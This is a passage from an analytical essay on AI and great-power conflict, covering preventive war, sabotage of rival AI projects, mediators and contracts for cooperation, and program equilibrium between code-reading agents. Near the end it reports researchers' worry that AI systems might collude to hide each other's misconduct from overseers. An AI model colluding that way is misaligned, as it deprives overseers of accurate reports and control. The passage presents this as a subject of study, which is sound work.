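Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), an essay collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that AI is unlikely to shift power very far between nuclear-armed states, because nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of the United States', yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Even if AI made the American economy many times larger, North Korea would still be dangerous to invade.

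To change this, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand, so even a very capable AI could not reliably estimate the odds of success. The target could also use decoys to make this harder. A defender against missiles would face similar problems, and an enemy could get around even a perfect missile defence by smuggling small nuclear bombs into the country, as traffickers do with drugs.

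Fearon also expects delays between the idea for a weapon and its use, because factories have to build it and armies have to reorganise and train. In Powell's model, such delays help preserve peace by spreading the shift in power over more periods.

The best reply is that countermeasures also take time. A state whose submarines suddenly became easier to find might be exposed for months before it could adapt. Fearon accepts that AI could weaken some existing nuclear forces and that states' efforts to restore them could be dangerous, but he still considers a planned first strike unlikely. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears that the other will fire first, and he proposes making retaliatory forces harder to destroy.

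The argument also covers only part of what states fight over. Fearon concedes that the first state to use AI well in battle might seize territory that matters less to its opponent than survival. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. The argument also offers little reassurance to states with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally. But Fearon makes a strong case that no state could count on AI to let it conquer a major nuclear power.

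### Fear of a shift that never comes

A government has to act on its forecast of the future balance of power, and these forecasts differ widely. According to one estimate, a country that alone had superintelligence would be more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. A reader replied that the chance was below 10%, for reasons much like Fearon's.

In the worked example, this disagreement could determine whether B fights. Suppose B's chance of winning will fall to 10% if A gains a big advantage from AI and will otherwise stay at 40%. If B assigns probability r to that advantage, the best peace A can offer is worth 415 − 270r to B, again assuming that A later pushes B to its minimum. War now is worth 350, so B fights if r is above about 24%. It therefore fights if it accepts the 50% estimate and makes peace if it accepts the 10% estimate, whichever is right.

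Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same collection that a leader who believed a rival was close to using AI to disarm a nuclear power might attack, even if AI could never do this. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 out of similar desperation, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same way if they were about to lose the race to AGI decisively. He therefore advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. The American government would struggle to follow this advice, because AI companies have strong reasons to make dramatic claims to investors, and those claims reach a wider audience than the government's statements.

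Exercises provide some evidence that beliefs matter in this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series in which participants recommended how the American government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. But participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of their recommendations, so real leaders might be more cautious.

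Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* presents a framework of the variables that affect the risk of preventive war. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and concludes that the probability of war is low. An attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI appears more likely than one to prevent a monopoly. This fits Powell's model, because a state with a monopoly is at its strongest and expects its advantage to shrink as others catch up. However, the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the four years when it alone had atomic bombs.

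The newsletter Import AI drew a dilemma from this research. Telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but it could also give them a reason to attack. Keeping quiet would hardly be safe either, because leaders would still hear the companies' claims.

Leaders may also see no sudden threat. Another reader of the essay on superintelligence expects rivals to view superintelligence mostly as a harmless commercial product whose military uses spread gradually, as computers' did. Mueller notes that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and try to put them to better use. In that case, an attack would destroy something China hoped to benefit from.

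### Is it safer to move quickly?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree in their chapters about whether slower progress would be safer. Kreps thinks that most of the danger lies in the period before AGI, when states are unsure of one another's abilities, intentions and limits. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period between 1945 and 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. The longer the uncertainty lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge each other, so Kreps would rather move through it quickly. This would require enough openness for governments to follow their rivals' progress, for instance through published test results and estimates of computing power. AGI might then reduce misunderstandings by simulating how each side would react in a crisis.

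Brundage thinks rapid AI progress is itself dangerous. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of investment in diplomacy, military contacts and ideas such as mutually assured destruction. AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months, leaving no time for similar efforts. A state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel compelled to strike on incomplete information. Rapid progress also encourages companies to neglect safety and security. Developers that once held models back for many months now often give outside testers only days or weeks.

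Kreps and Brundage also assumed very different timelines. Kreps expected full AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to what Brundage predicted.

Powell's model supports Brundage's view on speed, because a faster shift in power makes war more likely even though the model has no uncertainty for AGI to remove. Reducing uncertainty can even lead to war. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Hitler while it was unsure how much he wanted. As it became more certain of his aims, it also became more certain that it could not accept them, and it went to war.

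Kreps's best defence is that slow progress could produce a long series of secret systems that are almost AGI, each of which might alarm a rival. The part of her argument about transparency also has good support. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises work with Alexandre Debs on shifts in power that result from a state's own military investments. If rivals could see those investments perfectly, a state would not make one large enough to provoke a preventive war, so this kind of war requires some uncertainty about what the state is doing.

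AI fits this theory imperfectly, because companies develop it for profit and a government cannot give up AI as it could a missile programme. Openness is also hard to arrange because, as Kreps acknowledges, it creates a prisoner's dilemma in which a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that does not.

### Sabotage instead of war

If nuclear weapons make a major war too destructive to risk, a state that fears falling behind may look for a less destructive way to stop its rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to sabotage a rival's project before it can give the rival a decisive advantage. They call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. As in Debs and Monteiro's work, the threat is supposed to deter a state from starting a project that others would attack.

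States have used cyberattacks, sabotage, assassination and air strikes against nuclear programmes before. Mueller lists data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers among the possible targets in a campaign against AI. Covert attacks are especially hard to deter because the victim may not know whom to punish. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter an attack, since a state losing the race might willingly give up its own AI project to stop the leader's.

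However, an attack small enough to hide may not achieve much. The American AI industry is so large and spread out that physically crippling it would take far more than a few limited strikes, and an attack on that scale could lead to the war that sabotage was meant to avoid. Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy also requires the rivals to agree, at least tacitly, on what would justify an attack. Brundage would let a coalition threaten force only against a state that had clearly broken agreed safety standards. He distinguishes this from a preventive strike, which arises partly because no such standards exist. But Mueller points out that a rival can safely go right up to a known limit.

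*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes that great powers rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience rather than on threats to attack each other over AI. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever reaches AGI first. These measures would make sabotage less tempting. But if the leader's project became impossible to sabotage, a rival that still expected to lose its independence would have to choose between accepting that loss and starting a larger war. Mueller recognises that a country cannot protect its AI projects as fully as possible while also leaving them vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals.

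## Can agents or rules be designed so that cooperating is always the best choice?

A designer can try to make cooperation dominant by building agents that give weight to the other side's interests, by moving payments between the players, or by letting a third party choose for them. All three work in theory, but the first doesn't change the incentives of the states that deploy the agents, and the other two need an enforcer.

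### Agents that care about the other side

Suppose an AI agent maximises its own side's payoff plus w times the other side's. With T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperating lowers its own side's payoff by 1 and raises the other side's by 2, whatever the other side does. The agent therefore values cooperating 2w − 1 more than defecting, so cooperation is strictly dominant for it if w is above 0.5. The table shows how it values each outcome if w is 0.75.

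| The agent's own choice | Other side cooperates | Other side defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 + 0.75 × 2 = 3.5 | 0 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 |
| Defect | 3 + 0.75 × 0 = 3 | 1 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.75 |

In general, w must exceed (T − R) / (R − S) for the agent to cooperate with a cooperator, and (P − S) / (T − P) for it to cooperate with a defector. If S is −3 because being caught disarmed means ruin, these thresholds are 0.2 and 2. An agent with w = 0.75 would then be in a trust game. It would disarm while its rival stayed armed only if it cared more than twice as much about the rival as about its own side.

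The states are still in a prisoner's dilemma when they choose which agents to deploy, as they are with an agent that values both sides' payoffs equally. Making the agent's values public doesn't help, because if state A publishes the design of an agent with w at 0.75, state B knows it will face a cooperator and earns 3 by sending a defector.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) warns that selfish defectors may exploit agents trained for the common good. It notes that a designer can set the goals of a self-driving car but not those of its users. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares rules meant to sustain cooperation between AI models, raises a similar objection to prompting or training models to be kinder. That approach works only if users and developers want kind models, and in one-off dilemmas the pressure to earn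 high payoffs tends to favour defectors.

Caring agents are most useful where one owner controls all of them, such as a company with its own fleet of delivery robots. No single owner controls the agents of rival states. A treaty could require every state to deploy agents with w above 0.5, but each state would gain by breaking it, so the treaty would need enforcement too.

### Making the defector pay

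Suppose instead that an enforcer makes a lone defector transfer an amount t to the state it exploited. The defector's payoff falls from 3 to 3 − t, and the victim's rises from 0 to t. The table shows the payoffs when t is 1.5.

| A state's own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 1.5 |
| Defect | 1.5 | 1 |

Cooperating now gives a state a payoff 0.5 higher whatever the other state does. It is strictly dominant for any t above 1, while at exactly 1 a state would be indifferent. This test applies to the states' own payoffs, so it also covers their choice of software. A state that sends a defecting agent against a cooperating one has to pay for what the agent does.

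The payment works because it punishes the defector and compensates the victim. If the enforcer fined a lone defector 1.5 but kept the money, a state facing a defector would still get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The fine would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game, but it wouldn't make cooperation dominant.

In general, t must exceed both T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and P − S, the loss from being exploited. If S is −3, t must be above 4, which is more than the 3 the defector gets by defecting. Compensating a ruined state may therefore cost more than the aggressor gained.

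Tewolde and colleagues use a similar contract for any number of players. Each cooperator collects a payment M from every other player, and the payments cancel out if all cooperate. With two players, this gives the same table as above. With eight, a cooperator collects from seven others, so each payment can be about a seventh as large and still give the same incentive.

### Would a state sign?

No government can impose such a contract on sovereign states, so they have to accept it first. Suppose the contract binds only if both states sign. If they do, cooperating is strictly dominant and each gets 2. If either refuses, they play the original game, both defect and each gets 1.

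| A state's own choice | Other signs | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 1 |
| Refuse | 1 | 1 |

Signing is weakly dominant because it is never worse than refusing and is better if the other state signs. But this depends on both states playing rationally afterwards. If a state knew that its rival would cooperate even without a contract, it could refuse to sign, defect and get 3. A state that sends an agent with w above 0.5 may therefore weaken its rival's reason to sign. States have a reason to sign only if the agents are willing to defect without a contract.

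The states also have to agree on which contract to sign. Suppose a contract adds a fixed fee of 0.8 from B to A. Both states would still cooperate, with A getting 2.8 and B getting 1.2. If this were the only contract on offer, B would do better to sign than to refuse. But any fee below 1 in either direction leaves both states better off than mutual defection, so they have to bargain over the fee. The obstacles Fearon described, such as private information about strength, could then prevent a deal.

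*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea of an optional contract to an AI race. In its model, safety precautions lower a team's payoff in every round and limit its speed to 1, while a team that skips them works at a higher speed, s. Teams copy the strategies that earn the most. If s is 1.5, safe development is better for the group when the chance of disaster is above 33%, but safe behaviour spreads on its own only when that chance is above 78%.

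Punishing every unsafe team can improve safety in the range between these figures, but it also suppresses risk-taking below 33%, where risk-taking is beneficial in the model. Han and colleagues instead let teams pledge to be safe. The pledge binds only if all parties make it, and anyone who then breaks it loses speed. Either an outside institution imposes this penalty, or the other team does and loses some speed itself. These pledges improved safety more than punishment alone in the range where private and group interests conflict.

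This is encouraging, but in the model a disaster destroys only the gains of the team that took the risk. If an unsafe AI system could harm everyone, letting teams opt out would be much more dangerous. The result also concerns which strategies spread by imitation, so it doesn't show that signing is dominant. Han and colleagues found similar levels of safety when willing signers acted safely even without a pledge, so unconditional cooperators may do less harm to a contract than they do in the one-off game.

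### When each side writes its own offer

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, show that one-sided binding offers to pay another party for cooperating can fail even when everyone has full information and courts enforce every promise. States that can make such offers may therefore still need a joint contract.

In one example, A and B can each contribute to a public good. Each gets 2 if both contribute and 0 if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If each promises to pay the other 2 for contributing, contributing becomes weakly dominant, which seems to solve the problem.

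But A can do better by changing its offer. Suppose B's promise stands and A promises B 1.1 for every contribution, including A's own. A then gets 1.8 if both contribute and 2.9 if only B does, which leaves B with 0.1. A does better by not contributing, whatever B does, and B then contributes because 0.1 is slightly better than the 0 it would otherwise get. A's offer commits A to free-riding and pays B just enough to contribute alone.

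This trick isn't profitable in every prisoner's dilemma. To get the other side to cooperate alone, a player has to pay it slightly more than P − S, which leaves the player with slightly less than T − (P − S). That beats the mutual cooperation payoff, R, only if T − R is greater than P − S. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, T − R is 2 and P − S is 1, so their theorem for two players rules out mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, both differences are 1, and the same theorem implies that mutual cooperation is just barely possible. Tewolde and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they summarise it as showing that one-sided payments won't achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

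This condition compares greed, measured by what a state gains from exploiting a cooperator (T − R), with fear, measured by what it loses from being exploited (P − S). If S is −3, P − S is 4, which easily meets the condition, so one-sided offers can support cooperation. Such offers should therefore work better between states that arm mainly out of fear than between states tempted by conquest. However, meeting the condition only makes cooperation an equilibrium, and the offers still need an enforcer.

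Where one-sided offers fail, Jackson and Wilkie expect other arrangements to emerge, such as limits on which contracts are allowed, agents who hold bonds, and binding decisions by third parties. Companies can usually find these under national law, but states have less access to them, especially in disputes about their own security.

### Letting a mediator decide

A mediator may need less power than a court. It is a third party, human or machine, that players can choose to let decide for them under a public rule. Navigation software does something similar when it chooses routes for many drivers. Drivers can ignore it, but it can coordinate those who follow it.

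In *Group Dominant Strategies*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz give a rule for the prisoner's dilemma. If both players delegate their move to a mediator, it cooperates for both. If only one delegates, it defects for that player. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the rule produces the following game.

| A state's own choice | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
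| Defect | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating is weakly dominant because it gives the same result as defecting unless the other state also delegates, in which case it yields 2 instead of 1. It requires no payments. Unlike signing the contract, delegating is safe against a rival that behaves irrationally, because a state that delegates gets 3 if its rival simply cooperates.

A player who delegates alone also never receives S, because the mediator defects on that player's behalf. Delegating therefore remains weakly dominant even if being exploited would mean ruin. This is a big advantage over payments, which have to grow with the victim's loss.

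The mediator must control the delegators' actions. If it only recommended cooperating, defecting would still be dominant. But it doesn't have to collect fines or forbid any action. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz avoid giving the mediator unlimited power to fine because that would make the problem trivial and the solution unrealistic.

With more than two players, one player's refusal to delegate can undo cooperation. Suppose three players each have one unit to keep or contribute to a common pot, which doubles in value and is then shared equally. Each gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if none do. If two players delegate their choices to a mediator that maximises their total payoff, and the third stays out, the mediator would contribute for both. They would get 1.33 each and the outsider would get 2.33, so the outsider would have no reason to join.

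The mediator can prevent this by contributing only if all three delegate. The outsider then gets 1 by staying out and 2 by joining. But if it stays out anyway, the two delegators also get only 1 each, although they could have had 1.33. They may then want to change the rule, and if the outsider expects them to, it has a reason to stay out.

Ivanov and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained an AI mediator alongside the agents it served. If they trained the mediator only to maximise welfare, agents sometimes refused to delegate because their interests differed from the mediator's or because they hoped to exploit those who had delegated. Adding constraints that accounted for the agents' own incentives solved this in their test games. The mediator could also achieve more if agents had to delegate for several steps at a time, but states might find that hard to accept.

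Monderer and Tennenholtz, who developed the underlying theory, proved more broadly that in any symmetric game, where the players' positions are interchangeable, some mediator can achieve the highest total payoff in an equilibrium where everyone delegates to it. Rival states are rarely in interchangeable positions, and for asymmetric games Ivanov and colleagues offer experimental results but no general guarantee.

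Even in symmetric games, the result is weaker than dominance. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz find that the prisoner's dilemma is unusual because the mediator needs to see only who has delegated. To get similarly strong results in other games, a mediator generally has to observe what everyone does, and in many games even that isn't enough. An AI mediator for a race among many unequal developers would therefore be much harder to design than the table suggests.

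### Why everyone might still defect

Theorem 1 in *CoopEval* applies to any outcome that every player prefers to a Nash equilibrium of a one-off game, such as mutual defection. It states that contracts, mediators, repeated play and reputation can each support that outcome's payoffs in a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player would gain by changing its plan alone at any point in the game. Repeated play and reputation also require a high enough probability that the game continues after each round.

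In the equilibrium used in the proof for mediators, each player proposes the same mediator, approves only that mediator, and delegates to it if it is chosen. If another mediator is chosen, everyone ignores it and defects. The proof for contracts follows the same pattern. In both, each player's plan makes sense only because the others have the same plan.

Tewolde and colleagues note that it also remains an equilibrium for everyone to defect and reject any contract. This is possible because signing and delegating are only weakly dominant. If the rival is certain to defect, a state gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so it gains nothing by delegating.

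Delegating can stop being weakly dominant if it lowers a state's payoff even slightly. If it lowers the payoff by 0.1, a state that delegates gets 0.9 when its rival defects, compared with 1 for defecting. Delegating is then worthwhile only if the state thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival will delegate too. This is still far below the 50% confidence needed in the original trust game.

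An outsider can eliminate the bad equilibrium. Suppose delegating costs nothing, and the outsider promises 0.1 to any state that delegates when its rival doesn't. Delegating then yields 3.1 against a cooperator, 1.1 against a defector and 2 against another delegator. This makes delegating strictly dominant, and the outsider pays nothing if both states delegate.

Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz build on Monderer and Tennenholtz's earlier result that an outsider can make any existing Nash equilibrium dominant by promising payments it ends up not having to make. In the trust game, for example, an outsider could promise 1.5 to any state that cooperates while its rival defects. That state would then get 1.5 instead of 0, more than the 1 it would get by defecting, so cooperation would be strictly dominant without a mediator. An ally's promise to protect a state caught disarmed might have a similar effect.

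The same promise is expensive in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation isn't an equilibrium. An outsider who relied only on rewards would have to pay each state more than 1 for cooperating, even when both cooperated. A mediator avoids this cost by first making mutual cooperation an equilibrium.

### Can any commitment outweigh survival?

All these results assume someone will carry out the rules. A contract needs an enforcer who can identify and penalize defectors. A mediator needs control of whatever the states have delegated, and an outsider has to keep its promise even when doing so becomes burdensome. States have no world government to do any of this. A state could post a bond before the game, perhaps as computing power held in escrow, but whoever holds the bond would have to keep it out of that state's reach.

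Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that no realistic commitment between states can change their relative payoffs when survival is at stake, and they recommend verification instead.

Payments seem unlikely to make cooperation the best choice when a state's independence is at stake. Suppose that losing its independence gives a state a payoff of −99. The defector would have to pay the victim more than 100, and the victim might no longer exist to receive it. A defector that had gained a decisive strategic advantage could also refuse to pay or seize the bond, and the enforcer would have to act just when its opponent was most powerful.

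But the claim is too strong as a general rule. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe nuclear retaliation as a credible commitment that protects states from attack. Retaliation lowers the attacker's payoff even though survival is at stake. If it cuts the payoff for attacking a peaceful rival from 3 to 1.5, peace becomes the better choice as long as the rival also stays peaceful.

However, retaliation doesn't meet the other condition for dominance, that S exceed P. It punishes the attacker without restoring the victim, so a state still wouldn't want to be the only one to disarm. It also requires states to keep the weapons they threaten each other with. And a superintelligence that could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as *The Manhattan Trap* assumes, would also remove the threat of retaliation.

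A mediator avoids the objection in another way, because it only has to prevent a delegator from being exploited, rather than make ruin bearable. But a rival might pretend to delegate, then regain control of its forces or data centres after the mediator had disarmed the other side. If the probability of this is e, a state that delegates expects 2(1 − e) + eS, compared with 1 for staying armed.

| Payoff S if the mediator fails | Highest acceptable chance of failure |
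|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| −3 | 20% |
| −99 | About 1% |

When survival is at stake, a mediator is possible in principle but must be extremely reliable. Controlling some data centres might not be enough if a state could continue its project elsewhere.

Katzke and Futerman also set a higher standard than cooperation requires. They define a working commitment device as one that makes cooperation dominant, but they mention a conditional commitment, in which A binds itself to cooperate if B does. In the prisoner's dilemma, B would then get 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A would risk nothing as long as it could see B's choice before its own became final, and the commitment would not have to include compensation for ruin.

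Conditional promises become harder to interpret when both sides make them. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that if both players in a prisoner's dilemma promise to match the other's move, they could keep their promises by both cooperating or by both defecting. Other promises fit no outcome. If two shops each advertise televisions at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50, each price would have to be $50 below the other. Agents that make conditional promises to each other therefore need rules precise enough to settle on one outcome.

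## Can AI agents cooperate by reading each other's code?

Programs that can read each other's source code can make precise conditional promises without a court or a mediator. Cooperation can then be stable even in a prisoner's dilemma played once, but it still isn't a dominant strategy.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which players submit programs instead of choosing moves. Each program receives the other's source code and then cooperates or defects. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own program.

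The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee with the same idea before Tennenholtz. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, two states that both submit CliqueBot get 2 each. A state that submits any other program against CliqueBot faces defection and gets at most 1.

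Sending a defector pays against an agent built to care about the other side, but CliqueBot responds to a defector by defecting too.

CliqueBot is fragile, though. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to end cooperation. Two governments would have to agree on the program down to the last character, and neither could fix a bug unless the other made the same change. They could list several acceptable programs, but only ones they already knew about.

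A program could instead simulate its rival to see what it would do. If both programs try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. In Caspar Oesterheld's solution, the program has a small probability of cooperating without running the simulation, and otherwise it copies what the simulated rival does. The chain of simulations eventually stops when one of the programs cooperates at random. If that probability is 5%, a defector expects 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 against such a program, well below the 2 it could get by cooperating. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers this approach more robust than proof.

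### Why two DupocBots cooperate

A program can also look for a mathematical proof of what its rival will do. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a program called DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), or DupocBot. It searches all proofs of up to k characters for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. Barasz and colleagues had earlier analysed a version without the length limit, called FairBot.

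DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, as long as its proof system proves only true statements. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if k is large enough. This result is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems to depend on what the other can prove about the first. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

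The explanation is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. It states that whenever a proof system can prove "if X has a proof, then X is true" for a statement X, the system can also prove X itself.

Let X be the statement "both DupocBots cooperate". Anyone who reads the code can see that if X has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes X true. This is the condition the theorem requires. The theorem's proof uses a statement L that refers to itself: "if L has a proof, then both DupocBots cooperate". Logicians know how to construct such statements.

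1. Suppose L has a proof. The proof system can confirm that this proof exists, and combining that fact with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. The programs find this proof, so they cooperate.
3. Steps 1 and 2 show that if L has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is just what L states, so these steps are themselves a proof of L.
4. Since L now has a proof, step 1 gives a proof that both programs cooperate. Each program finds it and does so.

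The argument does not require an endless chain of one program reasoning about the other. It also applies to programs that must stop searching for a proof at some point, because a version of the theorem covers proofs of limited length.

The outcome also depends on what the programs try to prove. Critch and colleagues describe DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots with a large enough k still defect against each other, because the same argument now applies to defection. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when the two types meet by showing that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other, so they must make opposite moves, and DupocBot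 must be the one that defects because it is never exploited.

DupocBot is much less fragile than CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots can cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages or different systems of logic. Rival governments could therefore each write their own version. The main practical problem is the time needed to find a proof, which grows exponentially with the proof's length if the program tries every string in alphabetical order. Critch and colleagues note that the search would take a fraction of a second if the programs tried the right proof first.

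### An equilibrium, but not a dominant strategy

The table shows a state's payoff for four programs. CooperateBot always cooperates and DefectBot always defects.

| A state's own program | Rival sends CooperateBot | Rival sends DefectBot | Rival sends CliqueBot | Rival sends DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
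| DupocBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A pair of DupocBots is a program equilibrium because no other program does better than 2 against DupocBot. A pair of DefectBots is also an equilibrium, since no program does better than 1 against DefectBot. No row has the highest payoff in every column. DupocBot, for example, gives up a payoff of 3 against CooperateBot and fails to cooperate with CliqueBot.

A better program can't solve this problem, because no program is even weakly dominant. Barasz and colleagues give a short proof. For any program p, the rival could send a program that defects against p and cooperates with everything else. Against that rival, a state that sends p gets at most 1, while a state that sends a different program that always defects gets 3. (If p is itself DefectBot, a copy with an extra comment in its code counts as different.)

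Delegating to a mediator was weakly dominant in the prisoner's dilemma only because the rival's move could not depend on whether a state delegated. But a program that reads its rival's code can reward or punish any feature of that code, including harmless ones.

Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet such an arbitrary opponent in practice. Restricting the set of programs can also make cooperation much more likely. Duclaux and colleagues examined eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, and simulated populations in which the programs with higher payoffs spread. Every simulated population ended up fully cooperative, although mutual defection remained an equilibrium. DupocBot was the only program present in every fully cooperative equilibrium. These results are encouraging, but governments choosing software for their security would not start from a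 random mixture of eight programs and slowly copy the most successful.

### How much do the programs need to see?

Duclaux and colleagues also tested programs without access to their opponent's full code. Each of the eight programs receives only a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. At a transparency level of 0, these probabilities give no information about the opponent, and at 1 they identify its program exactly. The programs also have a caution level, which is the minimum probability a program must assign to facing an opponent it would cooperate with before it cooperates. The payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

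The researchers tried 101 levels of transparency and nine levels of caution. They used two kinds of signal, one based on how similarly programs behave and the other on how similar their code looks. For each combination, they calculated the equilibria and simulated which programs would spread.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With behavioural signals and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the transparency threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for signals based on code. Programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency to cooperate.

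A state that betrayal would ruin needs far more transparency than one that could recover. The exact thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates for real systems, because they depend on the eight programs and on an assumption about a few matches whose outcome is still an open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold. A DupocBot that acts on probabilities can also be exploited, since its rival may not be the program it seemed to be.

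Duclaux and colleagues study this because they worry that AI systems might collude against the people who oversee them, a setting where cooperation between the systems is the bad outcome. Transparency that helps the agents of two states keep the peace could also help two AI systems hide each other's misconduct.

One of their theorems matters more for states than the experiment does. If each side can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the rival but makes a different move, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Revealing details of a program therefore helps only if those details constrain what the program will do.

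### Agents without readable code

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on huge numbers of numerical parameters, or weights, rather than readable instructions. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) adapts program equilibrium to such agents. In its simplest model, each agent has one parameter. Raising this parameter makes the agent more likely to cooperate and also affects its rival, which can read the parameter and responds to it with strength γ.

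Suppose both agents start out cooperating half the time. With the usual payoffs, cooperating slightly more often costs an agent 1 for each unit of added probability. It also makes the rival more cooperative by γ times as much, and each unit of that is worth 2. A selfish agent that learns by small adjustments therefore moves towards cooperation if 2γ is greater than 1, so γ must be above 0.5. In general, γ must exceed

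(T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S).

If S is −3, the threshold rises to 5/7, or about 0.71. Agents with more to fear from exploitation must therefore respond more strongly to each other.

Todorov and colleagues also let small neural networks learn how strongly to respond. Networks that started above the threshold learned to cooperate, while those that started with no response to the rival didn't reliably do so. So even if cooperation is possible, ordinary training may not produce it unless a designer starts the agents with a strong enough response. The model also gives each agent complete access to the other's parameters and a fixed rule for turning them into behaviour. Even with complete access, it is hard to work out a large neural network's behaviour from its weights.

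*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu et al., 2025) argues that feeding one network's weights into another is impractical, partly because very different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. It proposes that agents write their strategies as ordinary code and use language models to interpret each other's code. This approach lacks the certainty of a proof, but no general method can determine the behaviour of every possible program, and a language model can try to interpret code that wasn't written with proofs in mind.

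### Language models as readers and writers

Earlier attempts to read arbitrary code went badly. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The code was so hard to analyse that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

Language models do much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave them 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

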